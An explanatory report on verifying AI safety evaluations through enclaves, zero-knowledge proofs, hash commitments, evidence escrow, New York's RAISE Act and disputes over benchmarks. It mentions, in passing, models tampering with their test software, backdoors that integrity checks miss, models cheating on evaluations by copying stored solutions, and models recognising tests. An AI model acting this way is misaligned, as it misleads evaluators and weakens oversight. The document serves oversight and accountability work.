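Even secret code consists of small, publicly known operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Trask and colleagues' solution therefore lets each party black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Software called syft-restrict checks this automatically. The evaluator can't see how the model works but knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions.

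### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Google and four partners announced the first double-blind test of a company's own model on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) said in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's answers either.

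| Organisation | Its part in the test |
|---|---|
| Google | Supplied the model and the software that ran it; its cloud business provided the enclave |
| OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software | Supplied PySyft, which handles the submission and approval of each side's code |
| MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark | Supplied prompts that no model had ever processed |
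| AVERI | Encrypted those prompts, accepted the set-up, decrypted the answers and graded them |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran a separate test with its own private prompts |

The enclave was a Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel memory encryption and one NVIDIA H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The MLCommons prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask and colleagues call the benchmark version 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, so a reader can't be sure which hazard definitions AVERI applied. The Singapore institute tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

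The test worked for AVERI and Google, but the public learned almost nothing about the model from it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said it took no payment for the work, though its policy allows it to accept free API usage from developers, including Google DeepMind.

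OpenMined had rehearsed the method in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small, publicly downloadable model, and AISI supplied five questions from a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each side could approve or refuse every computation and that the evaluation took under two hours. MINT Research gives just over a minute for transferring the files and running the test, so the longer figure may include other steps. Neither side risked anything in the rehearsal, because the model and the questions were already public. The Gemini test was the first in which both sides took a risk.

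### Where the Gemini test fell short

Trask and colleagues are open about the test's weaknesses, although half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. One weakness is that some of Google's private code stayed in place, because running the model only with publicly available components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI could neither inspect all of this code nor confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation, but without that check it could not rule out that Google's code would copy its questions.

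Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report. The operating system's source code was public, but outsiders could not reproduce the finished file because each build uses a private signing key. The protection normally assumes that the cloud company has no stake in the test, but here the cloud company, Google, also owned the model. There is no sign that Google cheated, but the test protected Google's weights from AVERI better than it protected AVERI's questions from Google. A future test could use a cloud that neither side owns, or software that checks the chip manufacturers' signatures directly.

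The model, Flash-Lite, was also small enough to fit on one chip. Google had described it as the cheapest and fastest of its Gemini 2.5 models, and it had been generally available since July 2025. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, would need 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, and so at least nine H100s. Trask and colleagues name encrypted links between many such chips as their next milestone.

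The testers estimated the extra computing at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of the chip rather than on this test. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. Evaluators who get only a week with a model before release have no time to negotiate the agreements or the code review, so developers and evaluators would have to settle both in advance and reuse them for each new model.

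### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to verify test results for private models.

The developer first converts the model into a circuit, which is a long list of elementary calculations. This gives it a proving key, pk, and a verification key that anyone can use. For each test question x, the developer runs the model with its weights W, gets the answer y, and computes a proof π:

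Prove(pk, W, x, y) → π

The proof contains a hash of the weights. Anyone can use the proof to confirm that a model whose weights have that hash gives answer y to question x. If all the proofs contain the same hash, one model answered every question, and readers can find the score by counting the correct answers. A developer who made up an answer could not produce a valid proof for it.

This method keeps the developer's weights secret but not the evaluator's questions. In South and colleagues' design, the questions are public. Even if they were unpublished, the developer would see them, because only it has the weights needed to compute the proofs. The method therefore suits a company that wants to prove its score on a published benchmark, but not a secret test of bioweapons knowledge. The proof also reveals the model's general type, for example that it is a transformer, the design behind most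 language models.

The proofs are small and quick to check. A full set for a simple model that recognises handwritten digits took up less than 100 megabytes. Producing proofs takes much more computation than checking them. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, and South and colleagues tested only small language models, such as an imitation of GPT-2. If a model wrote 1% of the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed per attempt on its simulated networks, one attempt would need a million proofs.

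Proofs still take far too much computation for frontier models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, April 2026) calls them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters, though it gives no figure. Bicakci expects them to become a practical alternative to enclaves only in the medium to long term. Computing directly on encrypted data would hide both sides' secrets, but the main method is several orders of magnitude too slow for such models.

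For smaller models, customers can reduce the cost by asking for only a few proofs. The company answers every request at once, and a customer later picks some answers at random and asks for proof that the tested model gave them. If the company secretly uses a cheaper model for a share f of its answers, the chance that k random challenges catch it is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the company used a cheaper model for 1% of answers, 300 challenges would catch it about 95% of the time. The company must not know in advance which answers customers will challenge. Converting the model into a circuit also introduces small rounding differences, which the proofs have to allow for.

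### Seeing inside the model without taking it away

The Gemini test and zero-knowledge proofs deal only with questions and answers. They don't give evaluators the access to a model's internal activity that Apollo wants.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes giving evaluators access to a model's internals inside an enclave. Evaluators could request measurements of what happens inside the model through a standard interface, without ever receiving its parameters. For instance, an evaluator might request one number per answer measuring how strongly a pattern linked to the model suspecting it is being tested was active. A second component checks everything that leaves the enclave, to limit how much of the model someone could reconstruct from many such requests.

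Limiting how much data evaluators can take out should protect the weights well. An evaluator limited to one gigabyte could take no more than about a thousandth of a 1,000-gigabyte model. The limit protects other secrets less well because a description of a new design might fit on a page, so the content of each measurement matters as well as its size. The paper also tries to persuade more developers to take part by offering three ways to host the enclave, which spread trust differently among the parties.

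The enclave technology is ready for production, according to the ICML paper, but nobody has yet built and tested the measuring interface. The Gemini test suggests that the claim about enclaves is somewhat optimistic for the largest models, because Google and its partners used a single chip and could not reproduce the operating system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

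### Attested evaluation bundles

The people taking part in a test can rely on the enclave's report, but someone checking the result a year later needs a lasting record. Bicakci proposes one, which he calls an attested evaluation bundle, for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants shouldn't see the model or the scoring rules, because they could tailor their applications to them, but a rejected applicant should be able to check that the agency used the rules it had announced.

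The bundle is a signed file that links the input, the software and the output. The right-hand column of the table shows the bundle adapted to a safety evaluation.

| Part of the bundle | In grant review | In a safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original input | The application as submitted | The evaluator's file of questions |
| Hash of the cleaned input | The text without hidden instructions to the model | The questions after formatting |
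| Hash of the full prompt | Instructions, scoring rules and application | System prompt, scaffold instructions and question |
| Measurement and attestation | Model, scoring rules and software | Weights, safeguards, scaffold and scoring software |
| Output and its hash | Scores and reasons | Transcript and score |
| Timestamp from a trusted service | Before any appeal | Before any dispute |

The agency also publishes a signed list of the approved hashes in advance, so it can't change the rules afterwards and claim it had always used them. An auditor with the bundle, this list and the chip manufacturer's certificates can check that the approved software ran and that nobody altered the output. Bicakci notes that an agency that both runs the evaluation and keeps the list has a conflict of interest, and would prefer an independent body to keep the list. A developer that kept the list of its own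 approved models would have the same conflict.

Bicakci's signature covers the output itself, so nobody could check the signature without reading the output. In a version for safety evaluations, the enclave would need to sign only a hash of sensitive output, such as a transcript about viruses. The evaluator could then publish the signed record and deposit the transcript with a third party.

Bicakci has described this design but not built it. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues had already proposed running safety benchmarks inside an enclave, so the adaptation would return the idea to its original field.

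### What an attested result leaves open

Attestation can show which files an enclave loaded and whether anyone changed the results after they left it. But it can miss later changes to the software, because the enclave measures its software when it starts. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help in hacking tests, because if a model tampered with its own test software, the software would no longer match the expected hash and the machine would stop. But they explain that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had signed its report. A model that found a similar way in could do the same, unless the software kept measuring itself.

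Attestation does not show that a test is a good one. If OpenAI had run its virology test in an enclave, the attestation would have confirmed the scores, but readers still would not have known that the test's format hid the gap between o3 and o1.

Attestation doesn't stop a developer from choosing which results to publish, either. Trask and colleagues cite a company, which MINT Research identifies as Meta, that tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena and published the best one's result. Each of those tests could have had a valid attestation. Suppose 27 variants take a 100-question test, and each has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. The best score will average about 60%. Double-blind tests make selective publication harder, because the evaluator has to approve each run and can count them.

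Enclaves may also make elicitation worse, because both sides may have to approve each new version of the code, and tasks that need the internet won't work. PySyft lets a developer provide a fake model so that evaluators can test their code in advance, but they can't use it to find out which prompts bring out the real model's abilities. A low score from an enclave therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as any other low score.

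The files may also contain a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a rare trigger. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose attaching signed claims about a model's training and testing to the hash of its exact file, so that nobody can substitute another file under the same name. They accept that such integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor. An evaluator could attest a model that has one, test it honestly and miss the backdoor.

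Customers mostly want to know whether the tested model is the one on sale. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in an enclave during the test and in daily use, then comparing the hashes from each. Some of the technology exists. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes which model, software and system prompt it has approved. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design.

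A matching hash would be very strong evidence, but only about the files it covers. If it covered the weights but not the safety filters, a company could weaken the filters without changing the hash. As with border inputs, a mismatch would mean little, because one more step of training can cause it. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the Gemini enclave were the ones behind Google's public service, so even AVERI may not know whether its results apply to the version of Flash-Lite that customers were using.

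## Depositing the evidence for later release

An enclave's signed record is useful later only if someone still has the files it refers to. Developers delete old weights, evaluators close down, and transcripts can stay secret until the dispute no longer matters. To guard against this, the developer and the evaluator can place evidence in escrow with a third party, who releases it only on conditions they agreed to beforehand. Software buyers have long used a similar arrangement, in which a supplier deposits its source code with an agent who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt.

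No frontier developer appears to have deposited a whole safety evaluation this way, but each step is ordinary:

1. Before testing starts, the two sides list the files they will deposit, so that neither can drop an awkward run afterwards.
2. When testing ends, they compute a hash of each file, sign the list of hashes and publish it.
3. They encrypt the files and send them to the holder, who recomputes the hashes and opens a sample to make sure the files work.
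4. Their agreement names the people who may open the deposit, the events that allow them to, and a last date by which the holder must open it anyway.
5. When one of those events happens, the holder gives the files to the people named, who check them against the published hashes.

A deposit can be opened to selected people without being published. A second team might get access after making a specific written objection to the finding, while a court or regulator might get access at any time. The public might see only what is no longer sensitive, and only after a fixed date. Useful triggers for opening a deposit include the model's retirement, the closure of either organisation, a serious incident involving the model, and an accusation that one side misreported the result.

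Someone also has to pay the holder. If the developer pays every year, it can punish an unhelpful holder by not renewing, so it is safer for the developer to pay for the whole period in advance. A levy on the industry would make the holder even less dependent on any one developer. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a precedent in which developers' fees fund a new state office that enforces AI safety rules.

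### Publishing a hash now and the file later

The simplest form of escrow doesn't need a third party to hold the evidence. The evaluator publishes a hash of the file, keeps the file, and releases it later so that anyone can check it against the hash.

The evaluator should normally add a long random number *r* to the file before hashing it:

published hash = H(r, file)

Without *r*, a short file is easy to guess. If it contained only a score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The evaluator releases *r* along with the file.

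It is also practically impossible to prepare two different files with the same hash and choose between them later. With a 224-bit hash, that would take about 2^112 (5 × 10^33) attempts. But an evaluator could still publish two hashes, one for a report that the model is safe and one for a report that it is dangerous, and later reveal only the report that turned out to be right. Readers can guard against this by counting the hashes and asking what happened to any file that was never released.

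Hashing each transcript separately allows a partial release. Suppose an evaluator publishes 300 hashes for 300 runs. Years later, a checker picks 20 at random, and the evaluator has to produce exactly those 20, while the other 280 transcripts can stay private. If the evaluator had scored 10% of the runs wrongly, the checker would find at least one mistake about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

A hash does not show that the file's contents are true, complete or interesting, and it can't make anyone keep the file or release it.

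### Anthropic's hashes for undisclosed software flaws

Anthropic has used this method for security flaws that its models found in other people's software. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it could not describe most of the flaws because the software's maintainers had not fixed them yet. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published 15 hashes, seven of written reports and eight of code that exploits a flaw. The reports and code covered web browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen and cryptography libraries, among other targets.

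Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to its document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. It noted in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". By July 2026, it had not linked any of the 15 hashes to a document, but the deadline had not passed for flaws reported in late March or later. By early December the deadline had passed for anything reported before mid-July, so a checker can now hold Anthropic to most of that promise.

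Anthropic has since built a much larger public ledger. On 2 November it held 7,349 hashes, and Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, of which maintainers had patched 629. The ledger gives only the hash and a date until Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw. Anthropic then adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

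A reader checks an entry by downloading a file from the flaw's page and computing its SHA-3-512 hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the file's format, with sorted fields and no spaces between them, because one extra space would change the hash. Under its rules, Anthropic never removes a hash, which makes selective disclosure easier to notice. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash and date stay in the ledger with a mark. The file preserves the model's first severity rating, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite it after an outside firm disagrees.

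Anthropic has revealed some of these findings, and outsiders can check at least two of them. One is a flaw in the cryptography library Botan that let an attacker forge a website's certificate, and the other is a similar weakness in a second library, wolfSSL. Neither finding's page records an outside check of the hash, though anyone with the file can do one in seconds.

The Botan entry also shows why a date needs outside support. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) gives 28 March as the date of the commitment, but the hashed file contains its creation date, 14 May, so Anthropic almost certainly did not compute this hash in March. According to its dashboard, the commitment date comes from internal records and can be earlier than the hash. By 14 May the maintainer had already released a patch, so this hash cannot show that Anthropic knew about the flaw before the public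 did. The maintainer's records would be better evidence, since Anthropic says that the maintainer acknowledged its report on 27 March. The wolfSSL file does not have this problem, since Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) gives a creation date of 29 March and a commitment date of 5 April.

Outsiders can't yet check a third revealed finding, a critical wolfSSL flaw. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes the flaw in detail, but Anthropic is withholding the hashed file because it mentions other flaws that are still secret. An evaluator can avoid this problem by leaving references to other secrets out of any file it plans to release.

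The ledger doesn't verify the 15 hashes from April either. One of the hashed reports concerned a certificate bypass that became public on the day of the post, and this may be the Botan flaw. But the April hashes use a shorter version of SHA-3 and probably cover different documents, so there is no reason to expect the ledger's Botan file to match any of them.

About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, raised a more serious concern in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He found that Anthropic had not revealed ten flaws that were already past its 90-day limit, and that 168 more would reach the limit within a month. He also found the policy unclear. In one place Anthropic said it aimed to publish after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, and in another that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch. It could also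 grant extensions. Anthropic has since added entries, including a FreeBSD flaw whose absence he had criticised, but outsiders still need to know which deadline applies before they can call a release late.

A revealed flaw is unusually easy to check because the check doesn't require the model. Anyone can install the old version of Botan and try the forged certificate. That would confirm that the flaw is real, but not that Claude found it without help. Anthropic told Botan's maintainer by email that a language model had found the bug and that the researcher had validated it himself. A transcript of the model's search would be better evidence of how much the researcher contributed, but a ledger of flaws doesn't include one.

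### Escrowing the model itself

A 2026 proposal would extend this method from single files to whole models. It addresses two gaps in current practice: outsiders can't confirm that the model customers use is the one the evaluators tested, or that the published transcripts are complete. Operating systems handle the first problem better, because customers can compare each component's hash with a public list.

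Under the proposal, the developer first puts a hash of the deployed version in the model's name and serves the model so that the same input always gets the same answer. It then runs its system card tests inside an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs, and an attestation. Finally, it deposits an identical copy of the deployed system and commits in advance to a release schedule. The suggested trigger for release is when public models are already stronger on every risk the developer tracks.

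A developer could print any hash in a model's name, but if it eventually had to release the weights, anyone could recompute the hash and rerun the recorded prompts. That would reveal a false hash, so the developer has a reason not to publish one. Without the release, most of this deterrent disappears.

The proposed trigger is sensible because releasing the evidence would add little danger once public models had caught up. But requiring them to catch up on every risk delays the release. Open-weight models already trail closed ones by longer on hacking than on overall ability. If they trailed by 15 months on biological weapons, the deposit would stay closed for 15 months, even if they had caught up on everything else much sooner. A developer could also delay the release by adding a new category of risk, so the schedule should fix the list of risks on the day of the deposit.

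The release trigger also depends on the measurements that the escrow is supposed to check. Someone has to compare public models with the deposited one, and if they use the developer's original scores, any error in those scores carries over. For example, if poor elicitation had led a developer to underestimate its model's hacking ability, public models would seem to overtake it before they actually had, and the holder would release a dangerous model. The holder, or a team it appoints, should therefore run new tests on the deposited copy before releasing it.

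### A sample deposit

The table uses an invented case in which an outside team tested a model's hacking ability before the model was released. The developer and the evaluator keep different secrets, so they don't have to deposit everything with the same holder.

| Item | Sensitivity | Holder | What a checker could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high; a thief would get the model without its safeguards | The developer, with the hash lodged elsewhere, or a secure government facility | Rerun the test on the same checkpoint |
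| Scaffold | Low, unless it contains attack tools | The public, or an independent holder | Give another model the same tools and instructions |
| Tasks | High for the evaluator, since a leak spoils the test | An independent holder | Judge whether the tasks measure hacking, and run them on the released model |
| Grader | Moderate; a developer could train a model to please it | Whoever holds the tasks | Mark the saved answers again |
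| Transcripts | Varies; some contain working attacks or the model's raw reasoning | An independent holder with vetted staff | Recount the successes and look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test |
| Exclusions | Low, though sometimes embarrassing | An independent holder, with totals made public | Recalculate the score with the missing runs put back |
| Settings | Low, except for a private system prompt | The public, or an independent holder | Work out why a rerun gives a different score |

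The exclusions file lists every run the team left out, with the reason. It is small, but it may affect the result more than anything else. For example, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether METR left out the runs in which the model cheated. If a commercial language model graded the answers, its developer may retire it, so the deposit should include each grade and the grading model's explanation.

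Storing these files is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. An attempt that uses 100 million tokens produces very roughly 400 megabytes of text, so a hundred attempts need about 40 gigabytes.

Using the weights is much more expensive. Just holding 2 terabytes in memory would take 25 of the H100 chips used in the Gemini test, and running the model would take more. If the developer wrote its serving software for another kind of chip, the holder would have to obtain those chips or convert the software, and converting it could change some of the model's answers. The holder would also need guards, vetted staff and protection against hackers for as long as the deposit lasts.

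### How much to deposit

An evaluator could publish only a hash, deposit the transcripts as well, add the tests (the tasks, scaffold and grader), or persuade the developer to add the full model. Each column in the table describes the risk from the material added at that step.

| Objection | Hash only | Transcripts | Tests | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another target for theft | Nothing to steal | Moderate | A leak ruins future testing | Severe |
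| Hazardous content | None | Some transcripts | Some tasks | Severe if the safeguards are missing |
| Trade secrets | Little | Raw reasoning may help rivals | Mostly the evaluator's secrets | Severe |
| Litigation | Reveals that a file exists | Opponents may demand them | Less useful to opponents | Less useful than transcripts |
| Captured holder | No holder | Could hide or leak a result | Could leak questions to a developer | Could help someone steal the model |
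| Release that never comes | Owner may never reveal the file | Readers cannot recheck the result | Tests go out of date | Most likely, since delay is worth most |

Theft is a realistic worry, since attackers stole one of METR's keys in 2026. One safeguard is to set up the deposit so that no single organisation can open it. The holder stores the encrypted files, and software splits the key among several people. To split the number 7 so that any two of three people can recover it, the software picks a random line that passes through 7 when x is 0, such as y = 7 + 3x. It gives each person one of three points on the line, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points fix the line and therefore the 7, but a single point is compatible with any starting number. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that reveals nothing to someone with only one share. With a curve instead of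 a line, the software can require three people out of five.

Splitting the key also helps if a developer or government corrupts a holder. If opening the files takes three of five key shares, two corrupt holders can neither open them nor block the other three. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least three were would be about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single holder. That estimate depends on the holders being independent, and five nonprofits that all hope for access to the same company could give in to pressure from it for the same reason.

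A deposit can handle hazardous material by setting different rules for different files. A holder could let vetted biologists read a virology transcript on its premises and never release it publicly. Automatic publication after five years would be reckless for instructions that will still be dangerous then. The agreement should let the holder destroy such files at the end of the period, keeping the hash and a short description.

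The trade secrets objection is weaker for transcripts than for weights, because the evaluator has already seen the outputs and the deposit adds one more confidential reader. Developers may still fear that rivals could learn from the raw reasoning, and the holder could address this by keeping the reasoning sealed for longer than the final answers. It is hard to reassure a developer about depositing weights, because one leak could expose the whole model. It would be more realistic for the developer to keep the weights and give the holder a hash of them and a binding promise not to delete them. A second team could then ask the developer to run the model under supervision. The developer could still delete the weights, but their absence would at least be noticeable.

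A developer's lawyers may object that a deposit gives opponents in a lawsuit something to demand. But a court can usually demand records from the developer too, so the main change is that the developer can't lose or delete them. A developer that already keeps good records should not mind this much. The objection is stronger for evaluators' private notes, which may contain guesses that look damning out of context. Evaluators might stop writing candid notes if they had to deposit them, so the deposit should include only the evidence and the reasons for exclusions.

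The hardest problem is making sure the release happens. If it depends on the developer's agreement, the developer can delay it, and even Anthropic's fairly public process left Garrity unsure which deadline applied. A better default is for the holder to release the files on a fixed date unless a majority of the shareholders vote to wait. The shareholders would have to publish their reason, and each extension should be short. If there is no holder, the evaluator can at least publish the expected release date next to the hash, so that readers notice if it passes without a release.

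For most findings, it is probably worth depositing the transcripts, exclusions and settings, as well as the tests if the evaluator agrees. A second team could then recheck almost everything except whether the model would behave the same way again. Placing a full frontier model in escrow makes sense mainly at facilities that already guard comparable secrets.

### New York's record-keeping rule

Some laws require developers to keep evidence, but the developers hold it themselves. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which comes into force on 1 January 2027, is the closest of these to escrow.

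New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to the National Law Review, that version required developers to record and keep information on their specific tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing. They also had to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that the state's homeland security division and attorney general could see the unredacted protocols, and that an outside auditor would review the protocols every year. This resembled an escrow in which the developer held the files and the state could open some of them.

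New York then amended the law by adopting S8828 on 27 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the transparency reports developers must publish before deploying a new or modified model now follow the wording of California's frontier AI law. Large developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how they protect unreleased weights.

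According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers must also send the state's financial regulator summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the state will learn something about models that customers never see.

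This rule protects less evidence than a replication duty would. A developer that blacks out a paragraph about a biology test has to keep that paragraph, but the redaction rule alone does not require it to keep the transcripts behind a short summary published without redactions. The rule also covers only five years.

The replication duty in the version signed in December 2025 may no longer be law, because the March amendment came afterwards. Anyone who wants to rely on it should check the text of S8828 rather than a summary of the earlier version. If the duty survived, developers will have to keep something close to the settings, tasks and results in the sample deposit. A second team would still need a legal right or permission to see them, because a duty to keep records detailed enough for replication doesn't require developers to share them.

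## Contesting a finding

A duty to keep records helps someone who thinks a finding is wrong only if the holder agrees to look at those records again. AI evaluations have no appeals body, and neither developers nor evaluators normally have to answer their critics. It therefore makes sense to start with requests that cost the other side little, since the answers may settle the dispute or show exactly which test to repeat:

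1. Ask for the scope statement and the redaction statement. The two sides may turn out to be talking about different versions of the model.
2. Ask whoever holds the transcripts to rescore them under a stated rule. They can publish the new totals and keep the transcripts private.
3. Rerun the test, or the closest public one, on the released model, and publish the result with its settings.
4. Ask for a confidential review by a team that did not work on the finding. The developer has to agree to this.
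5. Go to a regulator, which may be able to demand evidence that the developer won't hand over.

Someone who has good reason to think that a model is dangerous now should go to the regulator at once.

### An outsider who doubts a published result

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer concludes that the model is safely below its danger threshold of 30%. An academic who suspects that the score is too low asks how many runs ended in a refusal and how many ran out of budget, and the evaluator answers 20 and 18. Excluding the refusals, the model solved 12 of 80 tasks, or 15%. If a larger budget had let it solve all 18 unfinished tasks too, it would have solved 30 of 80, or 37.5%, which is above the threshold. The academic can now ask the evaluator to rerun only those 18 tasks, without anyone having to reveal what the tasks are.

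OpenAI can see many of FrontierMath's private problems and solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models do well because they have seen the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for the material OpenAI has and the material Epoch holds back. On the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the held-back problems and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the scores give little support to the suspicion, though they don't rule out a small effect.

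An outsider who publishes a rerun should first check whether a difference in set-up caused the disagreement. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises Epoch's tests of this effect. One model's score on a science benchmark ranged from 74% to 80% depending on configuration. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11 percentage points. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, scored around 80% on the science benchmark through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. A critic who used one of the worst hosts could wrongly accuse an honest evaluator of doubling the score.

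Even the owner of a test may be unable to resolve a dispute from outside the company that reported the result. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that in 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 32% on FrontierMath for its model o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch had the questions and the released model, but only OpenAI could have shown how it got 32%. Epoch commented that no publicly available way of running the model reached that score.

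Critics who test models for dangerous abilities also risk losing their accounts, because their prompts look like misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). They suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, so that companies would not have to choose their own critics.

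Such promises would make reruns safer, but they would not give outsiders any new evidence. A developer could also withdraw a voluntary promise, so a law would protect critics better.

### Errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro

A critic can also contest the test itself, which is much easier when the tasks are public. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, both turned out to have errors in a large share of their tasks, but outsiders could read only the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

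Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 and published only 12 of its 350 problems. Early human checks suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Digital Applied. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the 350.

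Epoch then tested models on the corrected set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher and the rankings were similar. The original scores had therefore understated how much mathematics the models could do, but most claims about which model was better still held.

Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from about 35% before the correction to 72.5% after it. By a rough calculation, the correction could explain nearly all of this rise, but only if GPT-5.5 had failed all the problems that Epoch removed or corrected and then solved every corrected one. The old score matches 17 of the tier's 48 private problems. Epoch removed seven and corrected 12, so solving those 12 as well would give GPT-5.5 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. Chance or a different set-up probably also contributed. Digital Applied warns that the two scores come from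 different moments and have wide margins of error.

In SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, a model changes real software projects and its code is then tested. The benchmark has 731 public tasks. According to *What is SWE-Bench Pro*, a guide by the software vendor Verdent, it also has 858 held-out tasks and 276 private ones, which outsiders can't inspect.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. The next day a critic published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random public tasks that Claude had helped to analyze. The critic found tests that barely checked the requested feature, and one that a correct solution would fail because the test included a bug copied from the original project. A commenter who later audited all the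 public tasks judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable, reported this to the benchmark's maintainers, and got no reply.

In May the startup Datacurve had models attempt 30 of SWE-bench Pro's tasks and used another language model to judge whether each solution worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's own tests rejected correct solutions in 24% of the trials and accepted wrong ones in 8.5%. By those figures, the benchmark understated the models' success rate by about 15 percentage points on average. Datacurve had an interest in this result because it was launching a rival benchmark, but it published its data and the models' full attempts.

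OpenAI published its own audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* on 8 July, 135 days after its recommendation. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and in another, experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It did not review the 445 tasks that the software had not flagged, so the true share may be higher.

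The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's stored history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm replaced it with Datacurve's benchmark. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

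Public tasks helped people find errors. One critic needed a day to show that SWE-bench Pro, which is public, had serious problems. Errors in FrontierMath, which is private, went unreported for a year and a half, and Epoch had to find most of them itself. But finding an error doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. Epoch controlled FrontierMath, so it could correct the problems and retest the models within a month of its first notice. The critics of SWE-bench Pro could only publish their findings and wait for people to stop using the benchmark.

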